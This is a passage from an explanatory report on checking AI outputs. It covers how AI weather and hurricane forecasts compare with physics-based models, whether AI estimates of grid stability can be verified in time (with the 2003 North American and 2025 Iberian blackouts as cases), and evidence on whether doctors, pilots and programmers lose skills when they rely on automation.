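The newer results are convincing for temperature, but the dispute about the older ones is not fully settled. Smoothing explains why the single-forecast models' forecasts were too mild, but not why HRES had smaller errors. In the example above, a run that landed on 36°C or 42°C at random would have an average squared error of 18 on record days, twice that of the 39°C forecast. HRES probably had some other advantage, possibly from the data used for scoring. Van Velthoven and colleagues found that changing only that data could reverse the ranking of models in 2020. However, Zhang and colleagues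 had scored some of the models on common data, and HRES still did better.

The two new studies disagree about the IFS ensemble. Wessel and colleagues found that it predicted too few heat records, while Van Velthoven and colleagues found that it predicted too many of the most extreme ones. For its main reference data, one study used IFS analyses and the other used ERA5. Both come from versions of the IFS, so a physics-based model also helped produce the data used to judge the forecasts. Station readings, where they exist, provide a more independent check.

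Neither study repeats the experiment with the deleted storms. A local heat record in 2022 may well have been within the range of temperatures the models had seen elsewhere. The studies show that the newer models can forecast local records, but not that they can forecast a kind of event missing from the whole training set.

### Two hurricane seasons

The US National Hurricane Center (NHC), part of NOAA, first used AI-based models in its live forecasts in 2025. Its *Forecast Verification Report*, by Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), gives the average distance between the predicted and actual positions of each storm's center. The table converts some of these figures to kilometers.

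| Forecast | Atlantic, 3 days ahead | Atlantic, 5 days ahead | Eastern Pacific, 3 days ahead | Eastern Pacific, 5 days ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NHC official | 151 | 312 | 97 | 207 |
| Google DeepMind | 123 | 321 | 84 | 162 |
| HCCA | 162 | 301 | 106 | 225 |
| IFS | 190 | 323 | 131 | 252 |
| GFS (NOAA's physics-based model) | 238 | 671 | 145 | 295 |

HCCA is a consensus forecast that weights several models by their past performance and corrects their usual biases. The five-day averages come from only 59 forecasts in the Atlantic and 49 in the Pacific, many of them for the same few storms. Forecasters could also look at DeepMind's output before writing the official forecast, so the two are not independent.

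Part of the GFS's poor result came from Hurricane Melissa, which hit Jamaica in October. Michael Lowry explains in Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* that the GFS turned the storm away from the island too early. Four days before landfall, the official forecast had a major hurricane crossing western Jamaica and was off by only about 20 km, according to NOAA. DeepMind's model was the most accurate individual model for the track. If the NHC had relied on the GFS alone, it could have told Jamaica that the worst of the storm would miss the island.

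DeepMind did better still in 2026. By September 6, its five-day track forecasts were as much as 30% more accurate than the official ones, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). Those figures are weak evidence about Atlantic hurricanes, because NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026) lists only one for the whole year, Isaias, which was active in October.

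Forecasters cared about steadiness as well as accuracy. As Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii, DeepMind's track had the smallest average error but jumped back and forth between runs, while the official forecast moved steadily east. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the National Hurricane Center (NHC), thought the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner. The NHC knowingly gives up a little accuracy for steadiness, because officials can't start and stop an evacuation every six hours.

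### Why intensity is harder

Learned models have been much less consistent at forecasting a storm's strength than its path. Lowry reported that DeepMind beat the official intensity forecast at most forecast lengths in 2025. But Cangialosi and colleagues reported that it did better at only three of eight forecast lengths in the Atlantic, with one tie, and worse at all eight in the eastern Pacific. In 2026, DeepMind was about level with the official forecast, and HCCA did best.

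AIFS did far worse. Its 2025 forecasts put the strongest winds almost 29 knots too low on average, according to *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* (Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues, 2026). The paper attributes this to the model's grid, which is too coarse to show a storm's core, and to its training. If a network predicts an intense storm slightly out of place, squared error penalizes it twice, once where the storm should be and once where it shouldn't, so predicting a weaker storm reduces the likely penalty.

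Training seems to be a large part of the problem. ECMWF's *Evaluating training strategies in tropical cyclone forecasts* found that fine-tuning a model on chains of its own predictions, as for AIFS, improved track forecasts but made the forecast storms much weaker. Fine-tuning without the chains kept most of the gain in track accuracy and matched the IFS on intensity. DeepMind's cyclone model has a grid about as coarse as that of AIFS, but its developers also trained it on records of nearly 5,000 storms. Google DeepMind says in *WeatherNext* (2026) that how the model predicts intensity so well at that resolution is an open research question. This makes it hard to tell from the model's success when it might fail.

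Physics-based models are not necessarily better than AI models. The IFS had little or no skill at forecasting storm intensity in either ocean in 2025, so AIFS and the IFS could both have forecast a much weaker storm than the one that occurred.

A known, steady error is at least easy to correct. Maier-Gerber and colleagues trained a second program on storms from 2016 to 2024 to predict AIFS's errors. On the 2025 storms, the correction cut the average bias to about −2 knots. For storms that strengthened very quickly, the typical error fell from about 70 knots to 23, which is still enough to make a Category 3 hurricane look like a Category 1. The test was retrospective, and the developers have not yet used the correction in daily forecasting.

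The bias also appears outside the tropics. In *Northern Hemisphere Midlatitude Cyclone Intensity Biases in Machine Learning Weather Prediction Models*, Dacre, Charlton-Perez and colleagues (2026) followed more than 1,000 storms through one winter. Seven machine-learning models predicted the storms' paths about as well as the IFS, but had persistent errors in intensity.

### Combining the two

NOAA runs an ensemble called HGEFS that pools 31 forecasts from its learned system, AIGEFS, with 31 from its physics-based one, GEFS. The 62 together consistently outperform either set alone, according to NOAA's *NCEP AIGEFS/HGEFS Operational Verification*. AIGEFS forecasts stay useful about a day longer than GEFS forecasts, yet adding the weaker GEFS forecasts still improves the ensemble. The arithmetic in the previous section predicts this improvement when the two models' errors are different enough.

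Doubling the ensemble from 31 members to 62 explains little of the gain. For a well-calibrated ensemble of M members, the expected error score is proportional to 1 + 1/M, so doubling improves it by only about 1.6%. Added variety is a more likely cause. CBS News' *NOAA says its new AI-driven weather models improve forecast speed and accuracy* reports that NOAA was still working on the range of outcomes in AIGEFS, and mixing in physics-based forecasts would widen it. NOAA could separate the benefit of physics from that of a wider spread by comparing HGEFS with a mix of two different learned systems.

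In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett, the NHC's science operations officer, gives the same reason for using both kinds of model, which is that they work differently and so make different errors. He also calls the learned models' guidance independent. That is true of the forecasting step, but AIGEFS uses GEFS's starting states, and DeepMind's hurricane model starts from ECMWF's analysis. Forecasters therefore cannot detect an error that every member began with by looking for disagreement among the forecasts.

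### Why the centers keep physics-based models

A NOAA spokesperson told CBS News that the new AI models are not meant to replace the older physics models. NOAA estimates that a 16-day forecast from its AI model, AIGFS, takes about 40 minutes and uses 0.3% of the computing that the physics-based GFS needs, not counting training. Daryl Kleist of NOAA's modeling center added that much of the AI models' skill comes from training on analyses, which the older systems largely produced.

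ECMWF gives three reasons for continuing to develop its physics-based system. All its forecasts, including those from learned models, still rely on 4D-Var. Only the physics-based system can supply the full range of products at the detail users need. And learned systems that work without the physics-based system are "not yet operationally proven."

ECMWF is nevertheless trying to build one. Its prototype, GraphDOP, learns to predict future observations from past ones, with no analysis in between. It can produce forecasts for places that have no instruments. In one test, it reproduced a rapid freeze of sea ice from satellite signals alone, although nobody had labeled the ice in its training data. ECMWF already runs a real-time prototype and has compared its temperature forecasts with those of the IFS and AIFS.

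ECMWF hopes that such a system will be faster and more accurate, and that upgrading one model will no longer disrupt another. It would also be a better check, because an error in 4D-Var would not affect it. Both would still use the same satellites and weather stations, much as the asteroid centers share telescopes. If weather services trusted the new system enough to retire 4D-Var, they would lose the separate estimate needed for the check.

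## Can an AI estimate of grid stability be checked in the time available?

An electricity grid can collapse in less than two minutes, so its operators have to judge in advance whether it could withstand a fault. Part of that judgment is easy to check, because an engineer can show by hand calculation that a power line will overload. Checking whether voltage and frequency will settle after a fault is much harder. The standard method is a slow computer simulation, and researchers are training machine-learning models to replace it.

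The blackouts of 2003 in North America and 2025 in Spain and Portugal show how conventional checks fail, as do the sudden losses of solar and battery power that American investigators have studied since 2016. AI did not cause any of these events, but any check on an AI estimate would rely on much the same tools, data and models.

### What operators estimate

| Question | How operators answer it | Time allowed |
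|---|---|---|
| What is the network doing now? | State estimation fits voltages and flows to thousands of meter readings | A new estimate every few minutes |
| Would it survive the loss of any one line, transformer or generator? | Contingency analysis removes each element in turn from a computer model and recalculates the flows | A new list of risks every 5 to 15 minutes |
| Would voltage and frequency settle after a sudden fault? | Dynamic simulation follows generators and their controls through time | The same cycle where operators run it live, though a real fault can play out in seconds |

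The cycle of 5 to 15 minutes comes from *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an American nonprofit. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the continent's reliability standards, requires operators to assess the grid at least every 30 minutes.

Meter readings can be partly checked against one another, because power that flows into a point must flow out. If meters show 30 MW entering a substation with no customers or generators and 50 MW leaving, at least one reading is wrong. State estimators use more readings than they need so that such conflicts show up. They are less good at handling wrong information about which lines are in service.

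### An overload that anyone can calculate

Suppose three equal lines connect three junctions, or buses, in a triangle, and each line can carry 80 MW. A power station at bus 1 sends 90 MW to customers at bus 3. Some of the power takes the direct line, and the rest goes through bus 2, a route with twice the electrical resistance to flow (strictly, twice the reactance, x). The flow times the reactance must be the same on both routes:

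direct × x = detour × 2x, and direct + detour = 90

The direct line therefore carries 60 MW and the detour 30 MW, both within the limit. If the direct line fails, all 90 MW takes the detour and exceeds the limit by 10 MW. If either line of the detour fails, the direct line carries all 90 MW and exceeds the limit by the same amount. Bus 1 can safely send at most 80 MW.

If an AI screening tool labels the 90 MW transfer "secure," this calculation shows that the label is wrong, and the engineer doesn't need to know how the tool works. A real grid has thousands of lines, but a conventional program can quickly repeat the calculation for each one.

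The calculation is better for refuting a "secure" label than for confirming one. It ignores losses and assumes that voltages stay near normal. In Spain in 2025, lightly loaded lines helped push the voltage too high, and a check for overloads alone would have missed the danger.

### Why stability after a fault is harder to check

A short circuit near a power station briefly stops its generator from delivering power. The turbine keeps driving the rotor, so the rotor speeds up and its angle moves ahead of the rest of the grid. Once protective equipment clears the short circuit, the grid pulls the rotor back. But if the rotor has moved too far ahead, the pull is too weak and the generator falls out of step with the grid.

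For one generator connected to a large grid, engineers can work out the limit by hand with the equal-area criterion. Take a generator running at its rated output, which is half the most its connection can carry. Its angle before the fault is δ₀ = 30°, because sin 30° = ½. If the connection recovers fully afterward, the protection has to clear the fault before the rotor reaches the angle δc, where

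cos δc = (π − 2δ₀) sin δ₀ − cos δ₀ ≈ 0.18, so δc ≈ 80°

The δ₀ inside the brackets is in radians. If the spinning rotor stores as much energy as the generator produces in four seconds, it reaches 80° after 0.21 seconds on a 50 Hz grid, so the generator survives a fault that lasts 0.20 seconds but not one that lasts 0.22 seconds.

No comparable hand calculation covers a grid with hundreds of generators as well as solar plants and batteries. The solar plants and batteries connect through inverters, electronic devices whose software reacts within thousandths of a second and may disconnect them from the grid. A simulation therefore has to track every generator and inverter in very short time steps. A learned model trains on the results of many such simulations and then classifies a new case as stable or unstable almost instantly.

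A fast model that examines 20,000 cases with a few errors could well protect the grid better than an accurate simulation that examines 500. ERCOT runs most of the Texas grid, and its *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) explains that one of its security calculations takes so much computing that staff have to limit the cases they study in real time. ERCOT thinks machine learning might let them study more.

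Those errors are hard to find before the next cycle. Suppose the learned model clears 20,000 cases, a full simulation takes 30 seconds on one processor, and the control room has 100 processors and five minutes. Operators can then simulate 1,000 of the cleared cases. If they pick cases at random and find no mistakes, they can be 95% confident that the model wrongly cleared fewer than about 60 of the 20,000. Even one wrongly cleared case could cause a blackout. Operators would do better to use most of the simulations on cases the model rated as nearly unstable, and the rest on random cases in case the model rated an unstable one as clearly stable.

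### What a proof about a learned model covers

Formal verification replaces test cases with a mathematical proof about every input in a stated range. Suppose a tiny neural network estimates a stability margin m from a power transfer of x megawatts, and a positive margin means "stable":

m = 4 + max(0, x − 70) − max(0, x − 74)

The task is to prove that m is positive for every transfer from 70 to 80 MW. In that range, the first "max" term lies between 0 and 10 and the second between 0 and 6. A program that treats the two terms as unrelated can show only that m is at least 4 + 0 − 6 = −2, which doesn't rule out a negative value. Splitting the range at 74 MW gives the proof. Up to 74 MW, the subtracted term is zero, so m is at least 4. Above 74 MW, the added term is at least 4 and the subtracted term at most 6, so m is at least 2. The network therefore classifies every transfer in the range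 as stable.

Each extra term of this kind can double the number of cases, so proofs about large networks take a lot of computing. The proof also doesn't yet show whether the network is right about the grid, because a network that classified every transfer as stable would pass the same test.

The proof has to include the physics to apply to the grid. Chevalier and Chatzivasileiadis (2022), in *Global Performance Guarantees for Neural Network Models of AC Power Flow*, included the equations for steady power flow to bound the learned model's largest error against them. They tested the method on standard grid models of 14 to 200 buses, whereas EPRI (2026) is designing an AI assistant for grid studies to handle models with 150,000 buses. Ellinas and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness Verification of Neural Networks Approximating Differential Equations*, studied neural networks that replace simulations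 through time, and bounded how far a network departs from the equation it should solve and how the error builds up.

A proof could ease the time problem, because engineers can complete it months in advance. In the control room, a simple program would only have to confirm that the grid is still within the range the proof covers, and switch to full simulation if it isn't. But the proof compares the learned model with a set of equations, so if those equations describe a solar plant wrongly, the forecast will be wrong even though the proof is valid.

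### Approved models that did not match the plants

This has happened repeatedly with conventional models. On June 4, 2022, a fault near Odessa, Texas, led solar plants to unexpectedly cut their output by about 1,700 MW. NERC found that the models planners had accepted for these plants did not represent the protections and controls that caused the cut. A similar failure had occurred near Odessa a year earlier.

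In a May 2025 alert, NERC reported more than 15,000 MW of unexpected losses in such events since 2016. Planning studies had not predicted them, and NERC could not reproduce them afterward with the usual studies. The alert also covers battery plants, which connect through the same kind of electronics. NERC had investigated two unexpected losses of battery output in California in 2022.

EPRI describes two large blackouts. In Brazil in 2023, inaccurate models of inverter-based plants left the operator unaware of the risk. One 500 kV line tripped, others followed, and about 30 million people lost power. In Sri Lanka in February 2025, a long fault on a local network caused rooftop solar inverters to disconnect, and the whole country of 22 million lost power. The grid's owner then went door to door to collect event logs from thousands of inverters and used them to correct its models.

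Running the simulation again would not have caught these errors, just as rerunning CovidSim could not correct its value for R0. A learned model trained on the faulty simulations would reproduce these errors, so its agreement with the simulation would be poor evidence that the simulation is right. To check independently, engineers have to compare each plant's recorded behavior in a real disturbance with its model's prediction. This takes weeks, so they have to do it before the control room needs the answer.

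### What AI does in control rooms

Forecasting is the most established use of AI in grid operations. By August 2025, ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, had two machine-learning tools that predict how much charge is left in the state's batteries and how much power large flexible customers will use. They average the results of seven models and update their forecasts every hour for up to a week ahead. The seven models learn from much the same data, so they may be wrong at the same time, but operators see the actual figures within hours and can measure the error. A tool to detect faulty market prices was still in development. ERCOT listed machine-learning methods for tracing oscillations and speeding up security studies only as possibilities.

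Alarm summaries are at an earlier stage. A disturbance can set off hundreds of alarms, and EPRI has released a trial application called aLLarMa that lets operators ask about them in plain English. EPRI says the application keeps operational data separate from the language model and has built-in safeguards that eliminate invented answers. Operators can also compare each explanation with a table of the underlying alarms. That should expose a false statement, but it is harder to notice when a summary leaves out the one important alarm, especially for an operator who has stopped reading the full list.

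Some AI tools go a step further and advise operators on what to do, but most of this advice is experimental. EPRI's latest version of aLLarMa suggests basic actions. The National Laboratory of the Rockies is developing eGridGPT, which pairs a language model with a simulated copy of the grid, according to Choi (2026), in *Control Room of the Future*. The pairing is promising because operators can test a suggestion in the simulation before acting on it, but the test is only as good as the match between the simulated plants and the real ones. Choi names several obstacles, including confidential data that developers cannot train on and extreme cases that the AI has never seen. Researchers also have little evidence so far about how operators use such advice. Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues (2022), in *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations*, tried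 out a neural-network adviser for contingency analysis with a single pilot participant.

EPRI also has an assistant, Raphson, that uses AI agents to run engineering studies. An engineer approves the plan and reviews the results, and there is time to do so because the studies are for planning. In March 2026, EPRI was running trials on protection studies. It listed an agent for transient stability, the kind of problem in the rotor example, as future work.

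Automatic control leaves no time for human review. Relays have disconnected faulty equipment without human approval for a century, but they follow fixed settings that engineers can test in advance. PNNL, a US national laboratory, has researched emergency control by deep reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, usually in simulation. *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025) suggests that high-consequence uses such as autonomous protection may need a conventional fallback and a way for people to take over. If the danger lasts only seconds, the fallback has to act automatically.

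### August 2003: an hour to act, but no working check

On August 14, 2003, about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. The final report of the U.S.–Canada Power System Outage Task Force (2004) traces the start of the blackout to northern Ohio, where two separate safeguards had stopped working.

The regional coordinator, MISO, ran a state estimator that fed its contingency analysis. Shortly after noon, the estimator could not reach a solution because it lacked the correct status of a line in Indiana. An analyst fixed the problem but forgot to turn the automatic runs back on. By the time MISO noticed, another line's status was wrong, and the estimator failed again. It was not fully back in service until 4:04 p.m.

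Meanwhile, a programming bug had stopped the alarm software at FirstEnergy, the local utility, at 2:14. The operators did not realize this for more than an hour and took the lack of alarms as a sign that all was well. At 2:32, a neighboring utility called about a line that had briefly tripped. The call was independent evidence of a problem, but FirstEnergy's operators had no alarm to match it and discounted it.

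Between 3:05 and 3:41, three major lines sagged into trees and shut down. The first was carrying only 44% of its rated load. Each loss pushed more power onto the remaining lines, as in the three-bus example, and a crucial line tripped just before 4:06. After that, the cascade was too fast for anyone to stop. The task force found that cutting 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron before that line tripped could probably have prevented the cascade.

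Operators therefore had about an hour, enough for several rounds of contingency analysis or a rough hand calculation, but they didn't have a correct picture of which lines were in service. An AI summary built on the same alarm feed would have given the same false reassurance. A separate monitor that warned when alarms stopped arriving or the state estimate was out of date would have been more useful than a second analysis of the same data.

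### Spain and Portugal: 78 seconds

The grid collapse of April 28, 2025, which cut power to more than 50 million people, left much less time. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* summarizes the 472-page final report by an expert panel that ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission operators, set up.

The cause was high voltage, which depends on reactive power. Reactive power flows back and forth between equipment and the grid without delivering net energy. Lightly loaded lines produce it, which raises the voltage, and generators can absorb it to lower the voltage. Under Spanish rules, wind and solar plants absorbed it in fixed proportion to their output, so when their output fell, they did less to hold the voltage down.

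At 12:32, large renewable plants reduced their output by about 500 MW, and the voltage rose. Smaller plants lost another 208 MW. At 12:32:57, a transformer near Granada tripped, disconnecting 355 MW. Another 727 MW disconnected at 12:33:16, and 928 MW over the next two seconds. Each plant that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power, which raised the voltage and made others disconnect. The panel's leader, Klaus Kaschnitz, put the point of no return at 12:33:18, according to ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring* (2026). That was 78 seconds after the voltage began to rise, about a quarter of the shortest cycle for the operators' stability tools.

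Spain had shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power and could have helped, but operators had to switch them by hand. Only about 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected at 12:32, according to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026). Operators had no time to connect the rest.

The emergency rules were also a poor match for the event. Automatic schemes cut demand when the frequency fell, as designed, but could not stop a collapse that high voltage had started. Spain did not even have a voltage violation under the official scale for grid incidents, because voltage was more than 10% above normal for only 16 seconds and the scale counts a violation only after 30 seconds, according to the section of the final report reprinted in *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026).

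A check would have had to come earlier to be useful. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish operator, says its daily calculations always assume every generator meets its legal obligations. The panel found that several large conventional generators had reached their required level of reactive power less than 75% of the time. Some plants also had protection settings that disconnected them at lower voltages than the rules allowed. A calculation that assumes generators meet their obligations can be wrong even if its arithmetic is correct.

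EPRI adds that a generator scheduled for voltage control in the southwest became unavailable the night before and that Red Eléctrica did not replace it. As a result, fewer large generators were controlling voltage than on any other day in 2025. During the morning, operators made more than 100 manual switching changes that affected voltage. In one ten-minute period, they disconnected 17 reactors, put five lines back into service and changed the settings of a link to France twice. A tool that reports every 5 to 15 minutes would have described a network that had already changed. A fast learned model could have kept up with the switching, but if it had been trained on the assumption that every generator followed the rules, it would probably also have been too optimistic.

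### What outside investigators could reconstruct

Within two weeks of the Iberian blackout, Linnert, Burlakin and colleagues had assembled an account of it from public information (*Blackout and system restoration on the Iberian Peninsula*, 2025). Sensors plugged into ordinary outlets can record a grid's frequency, so outsiders could see the oscillations and the timing of the collapse without the operators' help. However, they could not always tell what had caused a change in frequency. For example, EPRI (2025) noticed a jump at 12:30 and listed three possible explanations: a change of market schedule, an ordered reduction in output, or a plant tripping.

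EPRI got further in its 2026 review because it had better data. The Spanish utility Iberdrola supplied measurements from 74 points on the grid, taken 50 times a second. EPRI calculated how quickly the morning's oscillations were dying away and got damping ratios of 1% or less. Many operators treat 5% as the minimum. EPRI also located the likely source near Mérida, in the southwest, but called this only indicative because it had no measurements from the power plants. The official panel, which had more data, attributed the first of the two late-morning oscillations to power electronics in one area of southern Spain.

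Iberdrola and Endesa, which own power plants in Spain, paid for EPRI's review, and it dwells on the operator's decisions. The official panel also had ties to interested parties. Experts from the Austrian and Hungarian operators led it, but its 49 members included staff from Red Eléctrica and the Portuguese operator, according to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*. Where the two investigations agree, as on weak voltage control, the conclusion is more convincing than it would be from either alone, though they used some of the same data.

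Neither the panel nor EPRI could fill every gap. WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026) quotes the panel as saying it could not identify why some plants tripped before the blackout, because their owners said they had no fault recordings. Some clocks were not synchronized well enough to establish the order of events, and the list of trips may be incomplete. EPRI could not find out which stability tools Red Eléctrica had in its control room, or whether they had warned of the voltage rise. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the operators had no warning or did not act on one.

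The panel's simulations also indicate that more capacity to absorb reactive power could have prevented the cascade. More inertia, the steadying effect of heavy spinning machines, would not have kept Spain's grid synchronized with the rest of Europe. These results depend on models of plants whose behavior the panel could only partly document, but the speed of the collapse makes the finding on inertia believable.

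The panel wants operators to save a common snapshot of the grid model immediately after any major event, and to agree in advance on how to share data. Regular snapshots from before an event would be even more useful for testing AI. Engineers could give a learned model the state of the Spanish grid at 9:00, 11:00 and noon on the day of the blackout, withhold the outcome, and see when it first raised an alarm. They would need a version trained only on data from before the blackout, and snapshots from uneventful days to count its false alarms.

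## Do experts keep the skill to check work they no longer do?

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued that automating a job can make the human part of it harder. Designers automate whatever they can specify and leave the rest to the operator, including emergencies. The operator must then handle the hardest cases without the everyday practice that used to prepare people for them.

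Most of Bainbridge's argument about industrial plants and cockpits also applies to forecasting. People recall knowledge more easily when they use it often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of the time relied on supervisors who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have that experience. Watching the machine is a poor substitute for running it. Even a motivated person can watch effectively for a rare fault for only about half an hour, and keeping a log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A company also installs a computer because the computer makes better decisions than the operator, yet it expects the operator to judge whether those decisions are right.

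Experts can fail to catch an AI's error for several reasons. Suppose an AI forecast of hospital admissions doesn't account for late reports. One epidemiologist used to correct for them by hand but has forgotten how. A younger colleague has never done it, because software always did. A third knows how but accepts the forecast because it is usually right. More practice would help the first, but the third trusts the forecast too much and needs a reason to check it.

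### Doctors who worked with AI

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied whether 19 doctors at four Polish centers lost skill after they started using AI. Doctors use colonoscopies to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021 the centers introduced an AI system that marks suspicious spots on the screen, and used it only on certain dates. The study compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the AI arrived with 648 that the same doctors performed without it in the three months after.

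The share of colonoscopies in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a different result from Norway. Thirteen doctors did 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers counted polyps of at least 5 millimeters instead of adenomas, so readers can use the table to compare phases but not countries.

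| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group changed significantly between the first phase and the last. In Japan, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed one center for three years with AI in half of its examination rooms. Detection in the rooms without AI did not decline.

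The Polish study has several weaknesses, most of which Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge. The number of colonoscopies nearly doubled after the centers introduced AI, from 795 to 1,382, mainly because Poland suspended its screening program and the centers took more patients from waiting lists. The centers with the best rates beforehand had the largest drops, which would also happen if good luck had raised their earlier rates. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, also warned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that something other than AI might explain the result.

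The 25.3% in the table is another reason for caution, because even with the AI on, the doctors found adenomas less often than they had without it a few months before. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors whose performance it had already weakened. But a heavier workload or a different mix of patients would also have lowered detection, whether or not the AI was on. The drop remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the patients' age and sex, but they could not adjust for everything.

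If the AI did cause the drop, the doctors probably hadn't forgotten their skills. They had almost 28 years of experience on average and still did nearly half of their colonoscopies without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that they became less motivated and less focused when the AI was off. That would fit the Norwegian result, because Pedersen and colleagues tested doctors after the AI had been removed, when they could no longer expect its help on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may be temporary.

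The studies that found no loss are not conclusive either. For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study. The inexperienced doctors gained well over a year of practice between the first phase and the last, which could have hidden a loss. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, found direct evidence on deskilling only in the Polish study and calls that evidence an early signal, which seems about right.

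### Pilots without the flight computer

Airline pilots have long worked with automation. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747 pilots in a NASA simulator. The pilots had an average of almost 18,000 flying hours.

The pilots' manual control was mostly sound, although only two of the 16 said they ever practiced with all the automatic aids off. When they flew an arrival without those aids, they strayed off course on one of 48 assignments and missed the assigned speed on seven, compared with four on autopilot.

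The pilots did much worse when they had to work out where they were. Casner and colleagues took away the flight management computer, which tracks the plane's position and sets up each leg of the route, and asked them to navigate by radio beacon. All 16 had learned this in training, but none still practiced it. Only one completed the arrival, the approach and the aborted landing without a significant error. Seven missed the point where they should have broken off the approach, and three descended below the published minimum altitude.

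The experimenters also secretly disabled the warnings and then made instruments fail. When one altimeter failed, all 16 pilots said something was wrong. Five of them never looked at the other altimeters, which were working, and all five drifted more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. Seven of the 11 who did look also drifted that far. Noticing the problem and looking at another altimeter were therefore not enough, because the pilots also had to decide which reading to believe and act on it in time.

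Casner and colleagues did not test the same pilots earlier in their careers or compare them with pilots who fly without automation, so some of these weaknesses may always have been there. An older experiment they describe, by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer (1971), provides better evidence of forgetting. In it, pilots trained until they were proficient, stopped flying for four months and then took a test. They still handled the controls well but had become significantly worse at mental tasks such as recalling procedures, keeping track of position and recognizing abnormal situations.

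### Programmers who learned with AI

A junior analyst who has always worked with AI may never have developed the skill to check its work. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested how using AI affects learning in an experiment at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used before. Half, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

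The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, a gap of about 15 percentage points. (The paper gives 17%, and Anthropic's summary reports averages of 50% and 67%, which do not quite match the difference in points.) The AI group was not significantly faster either. The largest gap was on debugging questions, which ask what is wrong with a piece of code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them themselves.

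How programmers used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal. Seven who asked it only about concepts and wrote the code themselves averaged 65% on the quiz. Four who had it write everything averaged 39%. Another four who kept asking it to find or fix their errors averaged 24% and took the longest. These groups are tiny, and the programmers chose their own approach, so the better programmers may simply have asked better questions.

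The experiment took about an hour, and the quiz came straight after the tasks. A slow start with a new library may not matter if people catch up over months of use. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn less with AI agents that need little input, because working out what to ask teaches them something. The programmers in their study used GPT-4o, an older chat model, while today's agents can finish such tasks without the user asking any questions.

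Evidence from outside the laboratory is more mixed. Choudhuri (2026), in *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, surveyed 331 developers at Microsoft. Many said that AI had let them do work they couldn't do before and that they had learned new skills, but the survey did not test those skills. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that controlled studies repeatedly find people's unaided ability unchanged or lower after AI help, but does not treat this as proof that AI is eroding learning on a large scale. Companies' usage data show how people use the skills they already have, but not whether they are gaining new ones.

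In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) points out that two programmers may produce equally good work with AI even though one has used it to practice more and the other to avoid practicing. Yao followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming site, and linked them to the rosters of two contests that forbid AI and supervise entrants in person. The results suggest that the contests' qualifying rounds admit people who add AI to their practice and screen out those who replace practice with it. An agency hiring people to check AI could learn more about a candidate from an unaided test than from a portfolio of AI-assisted work.

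### Having the skill but not using it

Parasuraman and Riley call excessive reliance on automation "misuse" and say it can lead to monitoring failures and biased decisions. The pilots who ignored the working altimeters knew how to read them, so skill alone does not prevent misuse.

Budzyń and colleagues cite two small experiments with similar results. In one, doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopies when AI was helping them look for polyps. In the other, doctors reading mammograms became significantly worse at detecting cancer when they expected AI support. Both were early laboratory tests, and neither shows how much these effects harm patients.

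People may also try less hard after getting used to AI help. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave people fraction problems and let some of them use GPT-5 in a sidebar. They then removed the AI without warning and set three more problems. In their first experiment, people who had used the sidebar version solved 57% of these, and the others solved 74%. But the researchers had excluded people who solved too few of the earlier problems, and weak participants with the AI could avoid exclusion by copying its answers, which may explain some of the gap.

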